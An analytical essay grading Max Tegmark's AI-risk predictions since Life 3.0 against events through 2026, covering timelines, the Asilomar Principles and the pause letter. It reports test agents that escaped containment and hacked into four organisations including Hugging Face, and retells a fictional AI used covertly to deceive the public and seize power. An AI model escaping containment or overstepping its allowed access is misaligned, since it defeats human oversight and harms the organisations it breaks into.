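# Max Tegmark's claims and predictions about AI risk since Life 3.0, compared with what happened

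## The scenarios of Life 3.0 compared with AI in 2026

Max Tegmark is a physics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who became known for his work in cosmology and turned to artificial intelligence in the 2010s. He is also president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that tries to steer powerful technologies, especially AI, away from large-scale risks. Tegmark (2017) writes in *Life 3.0* that he founded FLI in the spring of 2014 with his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the Harvard graduate student Viktoriya Krakovna, and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn. Their first major goal was to make AI safety research mainstream. In January 2015 they brought AI researchers to a conference in Puerto Rico that was closed to the press. The conference produced an open letter that over eight thousand people signed. The guests included Demis Hassabis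 of DeepMind, as well as Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who helped found OpenAI at the end of that year.

*Life 3.0* is Tegmark's popular book about where AI might lead. The title refers to life that can redesign its own hardware as well as its software. Bacteria can redesign neither, while humans can redesign much of their software by learning.

In Life 3.0, Tegmark defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as humans. By 2023 he had adopted a less demanding definition: AI that can learn and perform most human intellectual tasks, including AI development. A system could meet the later definition well before it met the earlier one. Superintelligence is general intelligence far beyond human level. An intelligence explosion is a rapid growth in capability once AI systems design better AI systems with little or no human help. Tegmark takes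 this idea from the mathematician Irving Good, who described it in 1965.

A forecast states that something will happen and gives a date or a probability to check it against. Each forecast here gets one of five verdicts: held up; partly held up, where the direction was right but the speed, the scale or some important detail was wrong; failed; too vague to grade, where no agreed event would settle the matter; and not yet due. A conditional claim, about what follows if something else happens first, gets one of the same verdicts once its condition has been met. A scenario is a story of what could happen, without odds or dates, so it can't be graded in the same way. For example, in the fictional technology boom in *Life 3.0*, a Boston company tests the first effective weight-loss drug without side effects, and a German company announces wire that superconducts at room temperature. Effective weight-loss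 drugs reached the market within a few years, though they have side effects and their makers developed them by ordinary means, but no such wire has reached the market. Tegmark predicted neither development, so neither outcome counts for or against him.

### The Omega Team

The boom comes from the story that opens the book, "The Tale of the Omega Team". Nautilus published a slightly shorter version as *The Last Invention of Man*. A small group inside a large technology company, the Omegas, has secretly built an AI called Prometheus. It lags far behind people in many areas, such as social skills, but the Omegas have pushed it to excel at programming AI systems, hoping to set off an intelligence explosion. It runs in a guarded room with no internet connection, but has access to a stored copy of much of the web. They launch it at 9 a.m. on a Friday. By 10 a.m. it has completed its first redesign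 of itself, by 2 p.m. version 5.0 has far exceeded their benchmarks, and by nightfall they have put it to work earning money.

The first income comes from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people are paid for small tasks such as transcribing audio. Prometheus can do about half the types of task. The Omegas have it write a small program for each, run the programs on rented Amazon servers under invented names, and take in more than two dollars for every dollar of server time. Customers pay after about eight hours, so the money doubles three times a day, or grows 9 percent an hour. The team stops at about $1 million a day because earning more would attract notice. Computer games seem the obvious next product, but a security specialist talks the team out of them because a game needs full access to the player's machine and nobody can be sure what a program written by Prometheus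 would do there. They choose animated films instead. Prometheus finishes the first by Sunday night, and the team's film site opens the following Friday. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month, overtakes Netflix after two months and passes $100 million a day after three, while the public believes that the films come from independent producers in places such as Yakutsk.

The later steps take years. Prometheus writes research reports, which the Omegas pass to human engineers as the work of colleagues at other sites, and within two years those engineers are making better computer hardware than any before it. Shell companies sell new batteries, solar panels and robots. The Omegas' free news channels appear within a year of the launch and win viewers' trust. About two years after the launch, the Omegas start using the channels to persuade those viewers, and they use personalised online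 courses for the same purpose. Parties that adopt the Omegas' seven slogans, which include tax cuts, free trade and open borders, win elections in one country after another. The Humanitarian Alliance gradually takes over the work of governments, until a single power runs the planet.

### The story and the events

AI now writes much of the code that goes into AI. In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* relayed Google DeepMind's report that AI wrote most of the company's production code. But people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of the code changes, and the company had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. The loop at the centre of Tegmark's story, in which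 AI builds better AI, therefore exists in some form, but it still involves people and takes months rather than the hours Prometheus took.

Skills have also arrived in a different order. Prometheus starts as a specialist in AI programming and learns film-making and politics later, whereas the chatbots of 2022 and 2023 could converse and write passable essays well before any system could finish a day's software work alone. The economist Robin Hanson, in his Overcoming Bias review *Tegmark’s Book of Foom* ("foom" is slang for a sudden leap in AI ability), noted that students struggle to apply a lesson to a slightly different exam question, so Tegmark must be imagining an AI that generalises far better than people do. Impett, in *Prometheus Wired*, complained that Tegmark disregarded the practical engineering difficulties of building a superintelligence. Both criticisms of the weekend timetable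 have held up, but they are weaker as grounds for doubting how far AI could go. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, records that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, a field that plays no part in the Omegas' boom in batteries, drugs and robots.

Mass-produced synthetic media have also arrived, but their audience is small. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), the music service Deezer reported receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Those tracks drew 1–3 percent of streams, and in 2025 up to 85 percent of their streams were fraudulent. Deezer labels such music and leaves it out of its recommendations, which must reduce its share of streams. Even so, this doesn't resemble the scenario in *Life 3.0*, where an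 AI-made catalogue overtakes Netflix in two months because viewers prefer it.

In *Life 3.0*, Prometheus can work out the fastest way for anyone to learn anything. AI tutors now exist, but three trials reported in 2026 had conflicting results on whether they help. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* found that eight weeks of teacher-led use raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* found only small gains in 18 Tennessee middle schools, similar to those from the same software without a tutor, and students seldom opened the tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, by Liu and colleagues, found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades at an American university by 0.37 standard deviations.

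For the last step, political control, there is no counterpart. No AI company chooses candidates or runs public services in place of a state.

The scenario differs most from reality in how the AI is confined, with Tegmark's fictional developers, the Omegas, showing more caution than real ones have. They keep Prometheus offline, run its programs inside a stripped-down virtual machine called Pandora's Box, and erase the contents after every task. Real developers put their systems on the open market. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and current models search the web, run code and operate customers' software. This difference is no reason to feel safer, since Tegmark argued in the same book that an AI with the wrong goals would need no robot body to cause trouble, "merely an internet connection", and commercial systems have had one for years.

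Mathias Sundin, the founder of the Swedish optimist site Warp News, has objected to the story because OpenAI worked in public. He is right, and OpenAI had already announced itself in December 2015, before the book appeared. But OpenAI does not release the weights of its leading models (the numbers that training produces and that make a model work) or most details of its training data, so outsiders know its products far better than its methods. Secrecy also only gives the Omegas time. Their power comes from owning a technology that nobody else has, and a well-known company could gain the same position if its rivals fell far enough behind.

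So far, events have not followed the plots in Life 3.0. Tegmark allowed for this in chapter 4, where he advised readers to be skeptical of his plots. He explained that he had started with the most sudden ones because people might need to prepare for them, whether or not they were likely. Those plots all have a single winner and a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within days. He then wrote that if the breakthroughs came in small steps over decades, other companies would have time to catch up, competition would push the price of Mechanical Turk tasks down to almost nothing, and nobody would earn the windfall that brought the Omegas to power.

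That conditional claim has partly held up. Progress has come in steps, over years if not decades, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell models of similar strength, with several Chinese developers some months behind. The financial evidence is more mixed. Tegmark thought it would be hard to double one's money even once a year against competitors with similar, nearly free products. Yet the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent income scaled up to a full year) rose from roughly $30 billion at the end of 2025 to $100 billion by July 2026. Todd and Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* both give the $100 billion figure. These companies also spend enormous sums on computing, so despite the growth in revenue there may still be no windfall in profit.

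The Omegas' $100 million a day comes to about $36.5 billion a year. Axios (2026) reported a combined rate of about $120 billion a year for the two real companies in late July. Some 60 percent of that was Anthropic's, or close to $195 million a day. Todd's September estimate for Anthropic is a little lower, at around $65 billion a year. Both figures for Anthropic exceed the Omegas'. Anthropic reached this scale under its own name, by selling largely to other businesses, and more than ten years after OpenAI's founding, whereas the Omegas needed three months. The business is still a small part of the world economy, at around a thousandth of world output by Epoch AI's estimate.

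One of Tegmark's remarks about the story can be tested. He expected the Omega plan to become easier if the digital economy kept growing and people could order more services online with no questions asked. The digital economy did grow, but passing off AI work as human work is profitable only while few others have the AI, and since 2022 anyone with a bank card has been able to rent it. By his own reasoning about competition, the money-making part of the plan became harder, so his claim failed for that part.

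### Twelve aftermaths

Chapter 5 describes twelve futures that might follow the creation of a superintelligence or a decision never to build one. Conn (2017) summarised them for FLI in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. In the table, "uploads" are human minds copied into computers.

| Who is in control | Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| No single ruler | Libertarian Utopia | Property rights keep the peace among humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences |
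| | Egalitarian Utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads abolish property and share a guaranteed income |
| An AI, with humans alive | Benevolent Dictator | An AI openly runs society by strict rules, and most people approve |
| | Protector God | A hidden AI promotes happiness while people feel in charge of their own lives |
| | Gatekeeper | An AI does little except stop anyone from building another superintelligence |
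| | Zookeeper | An AI keeps some humans, who feel like animals in a zoo |
| AIs, with humans gone | Conquerors | AIs get rid of humanity by means it does not understand |
| | Descendants | AIs replace humanity gently, and people regard them as worthy heirs |
| Humans, over an AI | Enslaved God | People confine a superintelligence and use what it produces, for good or ill |
| Humans, without superintelligence | 1984 | A surveillance state bans certain AI research for good |
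| | Reversion | Society returns to a pre-technological life like that of the Amish |
| Nobody | Self-destruction | Humanity dies out by other means before it builds a superintelligence |

Events up to 2026 cannot confirm or refute any of these scenarios. Most begin with a superintelligence, and nobody has built one. The 1984 and Reversion scenarios require a permanent halt to progress toward superintelligence, and no number of years without progress can show that a halt is permanent. The nearest verdict is "not yet due", but it fits only loosely because Tegmark gave no probabilities for the scenarios and subtitled the chapter "The Next 10,000 Years".

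He meant the list mainly as a set of choices, arguing that people should ask what future they want instead of what will happen. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents answers from the first 14,866 people to take FLI's online questionnaire, which asked whether they wanted superintelligence at all, who should control it, whether they would like an AI helper to be conscious, and which of the twelve futures they preferred. The respondents volunteered, many presumably after hearing of the book, so they are not a representative sample of the public.

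Tegmark never says in the chapter which future he prefers, as the study guide SuperSummary points out. He partly answered that question in 2025, when FLI called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. But according to a reader's notes on *Life 3.0* at sive.rs, Tegmark held in the book that the only workable way to give up technology broadly was a global totalitarian state, since any nation that refused to join would gain enough wealth and power to take over. Of the book's twelve futures, the one in which people ban AI research is called 1984. The 2025 proposal covers only one kind of AI, but a nation that refused to join would pose the same problem. Unless Tegmark now thinks governments can solve that problem without tyranny, his 2017 argument counts against his 2025 proposal.

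### Career advice

In chapter 3, Tegmark says he encouraged his children to choose work that machines were bad at. He suggested asking whether a job needs social intelligence, creativity or an ability to cope with unpredictable surroundings. His "relatively safe bets" include programmer, lawyer and artist, as people remember, alongside teacher, nurse, dentist, scientist and hairdresser. *Career Advice for the Future*, an extract he published separately, has the same list.

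It is too early to judge Life 3.0's list of safe jobs, partly because a child who was ten when the book came out is only nineteen now. Todd found no large effects of AI on employment by October 2026, and estimated that 5.7 percent of work tasks were done with AI's help at the end of 2025. But junior programmers or illustrators could have had a bad few years without much effect on an economy-wide average, so the average doesn't show that each occupation on the list has been safe.

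The reasoning behind the list has held up less well. Tegmark recommended programming as something machines did badly, but it is now one of the things they do best. For now, the parts of the job other than coding protect programmers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, September 2026). Creativity and "clever solutions" also seem to offer little protection, given the year's results in mathematics.

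Tegmark was more specific about which jobs were in danger. He wrote that machines were already replacing warehouse workers and cashiers, and that drivers of trucks, buses and taxis were "likely to follow soon". The forecast about drivers failed: nine years later driverless taxis operate in a number of cities, but driving still employs millions of people, and its disappearance would have shown up in the employment totals. He also warned young doctors not to become the radiologist who analyses images "and gets replaced by IBM's Watson". That warning has failed so far too. IBM sold its Watson health business in 2022, and *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), a commentary on the conservative site Townhall, reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had made a similar prediction about radiologists, now concedes that he was wrong. Bolt concludes that AI raises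 productivity without eliminating jobs, but one profession is too little evidence for so broad a claim.

Tegmark's less dramatic prediction in the same passage, that many jobs would survive while machines took over many of their tasks, is closer to what has happened in programming and radiology. His statement that writers, film-makers and actors would face no serious competition from machines "anytime soon" is too vague to grade. Within six years anyone could buy software that produced text, pictures and short films, but whether that counts as serious competition depends on whether one measures the machines' output or people's lost income. Deezer's figures show that the two can differ widely, at least for music.

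Tegmark thought that if AI progress continued unabated, most people might eventually become unemployable, as pessimists predicted, but that optimists might be right in the short term. The short-term prediction has held up so far, and it is too early to judge the long-term one.

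## When AGI would arrive: his statements beside surveys and other forecasters

Whether most people will become unemployable depends largely on when AGI arrives. Tegmark has discussed its timing for more than ten years but has seldom named a year of his own. Most of the dates attributed to him come from polls, forecasting sites or company leaders he was quoting. He could quote a forecast accurately and still give his audience a wrong date, so his own estimates need to be assessed separately from those he quoted.

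### From decades to two years

At first Tegmark reported median forecasts at least thirty years away. AI researchers at the Future of Life Institute's 2015 Puerto Rico conference guessed the year by which human-level AI would be at least 50 percent likely, and their median answer was 2045, according to the institute's article *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. Some accounts of *Life 3.0* instead give 2055 for that poll and 2047 for a second one at Asilomar, California, in 2017. The article also called it a myth that people who worry about AI think human-level AI is only a few years away, since most of them guessed decades. Tegmark told The Verge in August 2017 that some safety questions "might take 30 years to answer".

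By 2022 his tone had changed. In an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), Tegmark recalled that seven years earlier many researchers had believed a machine would need fundamental breakthroughs to do things like name the capital of the state east of the one containing Mount Rushmore. Developers had instead achieved this by adding data and computing power to fairly simple networks. Tegmark called this the worst case, because he had hoped AI would be harder to build and leave more time for safety work.

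In an episode of Lex Fridman's podcast released in April 2023, Tegmark argued that AGI would come much sooner than most safety researchers expected. He said that training a model only to predict the next word had produced surprisingly general abilities, and that current models were so inefficient that small fixes could bring large gains. That September, he said in a TIME profile that AI's power had grown "even faster than I expected".

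The claim that Tegmark predicted in late 2023 that AGI would arrive within three years probably comes from a social media post about Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' probability estimates. He was reporting the volunteers' forecast when he wrote that the time left to "weak AGI" there had "plummeted from 20 years to 3 in just 18 months". *2023 in AI predictions*, a list on the forum LessWrong, quotes the post and files it under November 2026, but warns that some people on the list were citing other people's forecasts. Tegmark clearly took the trend seriously, since he added that anyone still calling AGI a long-term possibility risked looking like a dinosaur.

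Weak AGI on Metaculus means a single system that passes a fixed set of tests. The Decoder explained that these include the mathematics part of an American college entrance exam, read from a picture, and all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The 747 forecasters at that point expected such a system in January 2026. A year earlier, they had expected it in October 2042. A later Metaculus page, with about 1,700 forecasters, puts it in April 2028. Tegmark correctly described the sharp drop in the forecast, but the forecasters later came to think their new date was too early.

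In August 2025, Tegmark gave a short timeline of his own. "We're two years away from something we could lose control over," he said in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, a magazine article about researchers who fear extinction from AI. In July 2026, on Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he again cited other people's dates instead of giving his own. He said most company leaders expected AGI between 2026 and 2028, though some thought it might take five years.

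| Date | Statement | Whose estimate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Human-level AI by 2045 | Median of researchers in Puerto Rico | Not yet due |
| August 2017 | Some safety questions might take 30 years | His own | Not a forecast of AGI |
| April 2023 | AGI much sooner than most safety researchers expect | His own | Too vague to grade |
| April 2023 | Superintelligence is a nearer concern than most people's retirement | His own | Too vague to grade |
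| April 2023 | Superintelligence probably less than a year after AGI | Metaculus | Not yet due |
| Late 2023 | Weak AGI in three years | Metaculus | Partly held up: right direction, but too early by the forecasters' later estimate |
| August 2025 | Two years to something "we could lose control over" | His own | Not yet due |
| July 2026 | AGI in 2026, 2027 or 2028, or perhaps five years away | Company leaders | Not yet due |

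The August 2025 statement will be hard to judge even in August 2027. The risk of people losing control of a system can be real even if that never happens, and Tegmark named no event that would prove him wrong.

### Whether AGI already exists

Asked in July 2026 whether AGI had already arrived, Tegmark answered, "We don't have it yet." He defined it on that occasion as AI that can do everything as well as a well-educated human. As evidence he cited a paper he had co-written that scored GPT-4 at 27 percent of the way to AGI and GPT-5 at 57 percent. OpenAI released those models in March 2023 and August 2025, so the score rose by about one percentage point a month. A straight line through the two scores reaches 100 percent in early 2029, a little later than most of the company leaders' dates. This is only a rough check on those dates, because it uses just two scores and OpenAI had released several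 models newer than GPT-5 by July 2026.

His 2026 definition is close to the demanding one in *Life 3.0*. Whether AGI has arrived is less clear under the looser definition he used in 2023, which covers most intellectual tasks, including AI development. Current models write most of the code at leading AI companies and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. AGI in the 2023 sense has arguably arrived if supervised AI development counts, but it hasn't if the model has to do the work alone.

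Forecasters' dates depend just as much on the definition. In March 2023, Metaculus's estimates for weak AGI and AGI on the same day were about eight years apart (Leong, 2023, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*). The gap was wider in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers from the time of *Life 3.0*. Respondents gave AI a 50 percent chance of outperforming humans at all tasks within 45 years, but a 50 percent chance of automating all human jobs within 120 years. These answers are hard to reconcile, because a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

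### The TIME essay of April 2023

Tegmark's fullest argument about timing in these years is *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023), his only essay on AI for TIME that year. In it, he compares superintelligence to the asteroid in the film *Don't Look Up*, which politicians and the media refuse to take seriously. Four of his claims can be checked.

He wrote that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. The figure comes from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which wrote to about 4,300 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and got 738 replies (17 percent). Respondents were asked how likely it was that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median answer was 5 percent, as *Timeline of AI timelines* records, but 48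 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent. The median was 10 percent for a differently worded question, about human failure to control AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

"Half" was a fair reading, and it held up in a larger survey. But Tegmark narrowed "extremely bad" to extinction and treated the respondents as representative of the whole field. His comparison with astronomers is weaker than the number, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from known laws, while AI researchers have no such method for extinction risk and were giving their personal judgement.

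His second claim was that superintelligence would probably follow AGI in less than a year, "according to a reputable prediction market". He was again citing Metaculus, which estimated about ten months but isn't a market, because nobody there buys or sells anything. In a forum discussion, *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, one participant questioned how Metaculus could put eleven years between weak and full AGI but only ten months between full AGI and superintelligence. Another replied that nobody had ever shown crowd forecasts to be valid over such long periods. Tegmark's theory would explain the difference, since he expects progress to accelerate suddenly only when AI can take over AI research. But then the ten-month estimate restates his theory and doesn't independently support it. The claim can't be tested yet because, by his own account, AGI doesn't exist.

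Tegmark's third claim concerns the route from AGI to superintelligence. He wrote that it was naive to assume that the fastest route was simply to train ever larger language models on ever more data, pointing out that Einstein's brain had outperformed GPT-4 at physics on far less data and about 12 watts of power. The claim doesn't cover the route to AGI, and in his 2022 interview he gave scaling most of the credit for progress on that route. Because he wasn't predicting that language models would stall, their steady progress since 2023 doesn't refute the claim, and nobody can test it until AGI exists.

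Finally, he listed four things that he said developers should avoid according to conventional wisdom: teaching a powerful AI to code, connecting it to the internet, giving it a public API (an interface that lets outside programs use it), and starting an arms race. He wrote that the industry had violated all four. He was clearly right about the first three. OpenAI had sold access to its models through an API since 2020, its coding models powered a popular programming assistant, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot searched the web. Whether there was an arms race is a matter of judgement, but Google had reportedly declared a "code red" after ChatGPT came out. "Violated" is a strong word, though, because Tegmark had written the list himself and no company had promised to follow it.

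Later events have made the warning about the internet look less theoretical. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that experimental agents had escaped from a test that was supposed to be controlled. Tegmark said on Democracy Now! that one agent worked at its task for four and a half days, decided that the best way to finish was to hack its way onto the open internet, and then broke into four other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. He acknowledged that the incident had caused no enormous harm, but it shows that keeping a system offline, as the fictional Omegas did with Prometheus, gives less protection once the system is good at hacking.

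### AI research done by AI

The essay's urgency comes mostly from the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Tegmark argues that engineers use each year's technology to build the next year's, and that as AI improves, this work will need fewer people and eventually none. The time AI takes to double in power could then fall from years, the usual pace of human research, to weeks or hours, with only the laws of physics setting the final limit.

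"Eventually none" matters because the work that only people can do limits how much AI can speed up a project. If that work takes up a fraction *h* of the original time and AI does everything else instantly, the project goes at most 1/*h* times faster. If people's share is a fifth, the limit is a fivefold speed-up. To shrink two years of research to a week, their share has to fall below 1 percent. An AI company could therefore automate most of its work and still speed up only modestly.

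According to the Google DeepMind report that Decrypt relayed in October 2026, AI wrote most of the company's production code, yet progress had not sped up significantly, which fits this pattern. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu credited AI's help with a major part in recent gains, which is evidence against it. Computing power is a second bottleneck, which Tegmark does not address in his essay. An AI researcher who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips.

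The intelligence explosion is predicted to happen only once AI research runs with no people in the loop, which has not happened yet. On Democracy Now! Tegmark noted that many people had worked on the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. He described full self-improvement as pressing a button and coming back later to find the next model built. AI now contributes heavily to AI research, which supports the first step of the argument. But Google DeepMind's report suggests that this step can happen without a sudden acceleration, so progress on a timescale of weeks or hours seems less likely to follow soon after heavy automation than the essay suggests. Tegmark now wants a ban on fully automated self-improvement.

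### Other forecasters

The large surveys mostly gave later dates than the ones Tegmark has relayed since 2023.

| Forecasters | Year asked | What they were dating | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* | 2016 | AI better than humans at all tasks | 2061 |
| AI researchers, *Timeline of AI timelines* | 2022 | High-level machine intelligence | 2059 |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts | 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 |
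| Metaculus, Leong | 2023 | AGI | About 2033 |

Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests, have predicted even later dates. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in a 2022 tournament their median date for advanced AI was 2060, compared with 2046 for participating experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by spring 2026 their median was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. Those newer dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups thought 80 percent likely, so the experts' forecasts imply about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. Their definition is demanding, as it requires AI to handle at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in desk occupations at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

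These groups have a mixed record on nearer events. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 researchers' predictions about particular skills and found that only one outcome had fallen outside their 90 percent ranges, when AI failed to master the video game *Angry Birds* on time. The writer was much less impressed by the 2022 survey. In a March 2016 poll, none of the 80 leading AI scientists who responded expected superintelligence within ten years, and they have been right.

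More recent forecasts have tended to predict slower progress than occurred. Todd's October 2026 review concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters' median became 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2026, although the two surveys defined their targets differently. This is a reason to suspect that 2047 is also too late, but it doesn't show by how many years.

The predictions of Tegmark's critics have been no easier to check than his. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, said in 2016 that worrying about AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Contributors to *2023 in AI predictions* looked for a date before which Ng thought AGI would not arrive and found none, though one of them noted that he had put the chance of extinction from AI within a century at 1 in 10 million. His Mars comparison was advice about priorities, and it looks worse now that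 more than 1,100 AI company employees have asked for ways to slow development down. Robin Hanson's prediction on the same list can't be confirmed within the lifetime of anyone alive today, because he expects AI to need "centuries" to surpass humans at almost all tasks.

Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind at about the same time as Tegmark. In 2023 he said that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less, possibly even five. In an interview that Democracy Now! quoted in July 2026, he called a chatbot's original proof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős "the thin end of a wedge", and said that within 10 or 20 years AI might produce mathematics people can't understand. Neither forecast is due yet, and the first runs to 2043.

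Forecasters can be scored properly only if they made specific predictions. In 2023, Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, gave a 50 percent chance that a 2030 model would beat the median member of a university mathematics department at proving theorems picked at random from a combinatorics journal. Nobody seems to have run that exact contest, but given what models proved in 2026, they would almost certainly win it, about four years early. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a riskier forecast in April 2025, when he and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI becomes all-powerful by 2027. Much of it is not yet due, but readers can compare it with events month by month.

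Tegmark has offered nothing that specific, which limits the credit he can claim. He was right that AI would arrive sooner than most researchers thought in the 2010s, and right to insist that a distant median forecast was no reason to wait. But the dates he reported then were as distant as everyone else's, and he admits that the pace of progress surprised him too. There is no sign that he was more accurate on timing than Hinton or the better-informed experts.

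## What companies and governments did: the Asilomar Principles, the pause letter and the race

Companies and governments leave a public record, so Tegmark's claims about their behaviour are easier to check than his predictions about timing. But many of his statements about them are demands, which should not be counted as failed forecasts when nobody meets them.

### The Asilomar Principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar, California, that produced 23 guidelines for AI research, the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The principles have since gathered 5,720 signatures. The signatories include Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook.

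Most of the principles are too general for anyone to break. Principle 5 is more specific and says that teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Companies have cooperated in some ways. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. But OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which is close to the behaviour the principle was meant to prevent. By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, according to expert reviewers cited in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

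Those reviewers were working on the AI Safety Index, a twice-yearly report card that the Future of Life Institute produces with a panel of outside experts. Tegmark's own institute therefore does the grading, and he uses the results in his campaigns. In the summer 2026 edition, no company scored above a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports scores out of 4 of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, and failing grades for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The 37 indicators include governance and transparency, so a low grade doesn't mean a company's products are dangerous to use. The weakened pledges are better evidence than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's policy.

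Principle 18 reads "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." It concerns only weapons, as the Future of Life Institute (2017) explained, though people often take it to cover competition between AI companies. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had all banned military uses, gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Military work covers far more than weapons that choose their own targets, so this reversal doesn't by itself break the principle. Governments have also done little to uphold it. In September 2026, ministers at a forum the institute co-sponsored were still asking other states to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons.

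Principle 22 requires AI systems designed to improve themselves to be "subject to strict safety and control measures". Companies have mostly written their own controls on AI's growing role in AI development, and "strict" is too vague a word to judge whether those controls meet the principle. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*, an early critique, objected that without transparency the public would have to trust "technology elites" to follow the principles and to resolve their ambiguities reasonably. What happened to the pause pledges supports that objection.

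### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's next major appeal was much more specific. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a letter dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for developers and independent experts to spend it writing shared safety protocols. If the labs could not arrange a pause quickly, it called for governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". Fortune (2023) noted that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify compliance.

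More than 30,000 people signed the pause letter, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Musk. The Future of Life Institute (2023) admitted that pranksters or opponents had added some false names before publication, and that not every genuine signatory agreed with the whole text. Fortune (2023) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thought the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". It also counted Bill Gates and Geoffrey Hinton among the letter's critics, although Hinton was by then warning about AI himself.

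No lab announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but Google was already training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. Musk founded xAI the same year. A year after the letter, FLI's co-founder Aguirre (2024) concluded in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Governments had become more active by then. President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries had signed a declaration at the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

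So the request failed, but the letter contained no forecast that anyone would grant it. Six months later Tegmark told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had been "never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause". He said his main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. Musk had said much the same about his own expectations in June. Tegmark's account is plausible, but he gave it after the outcome was known, so it doesn't count as a prediction. On Lex Fridman's podcast that spring he had argued that enough public pressure could slow the race, which suggests that he had some hope.

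Others thought the fears behind the letter were speculative. Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* includes the objection that being able to imagine a terrible event does not mean it will happen. That is correct, and models stronger than GPT-4 have been on sale for years without causing a catastrophe. If the letter is read as a prediction that the next model would be disastrous, it was wrong. But the signatories have a better case for their actual argument, which was that developers could not predict what their next systems would do. OpenAI, for example, did not expect its own test agents to break into Hugging Face in July 2026.

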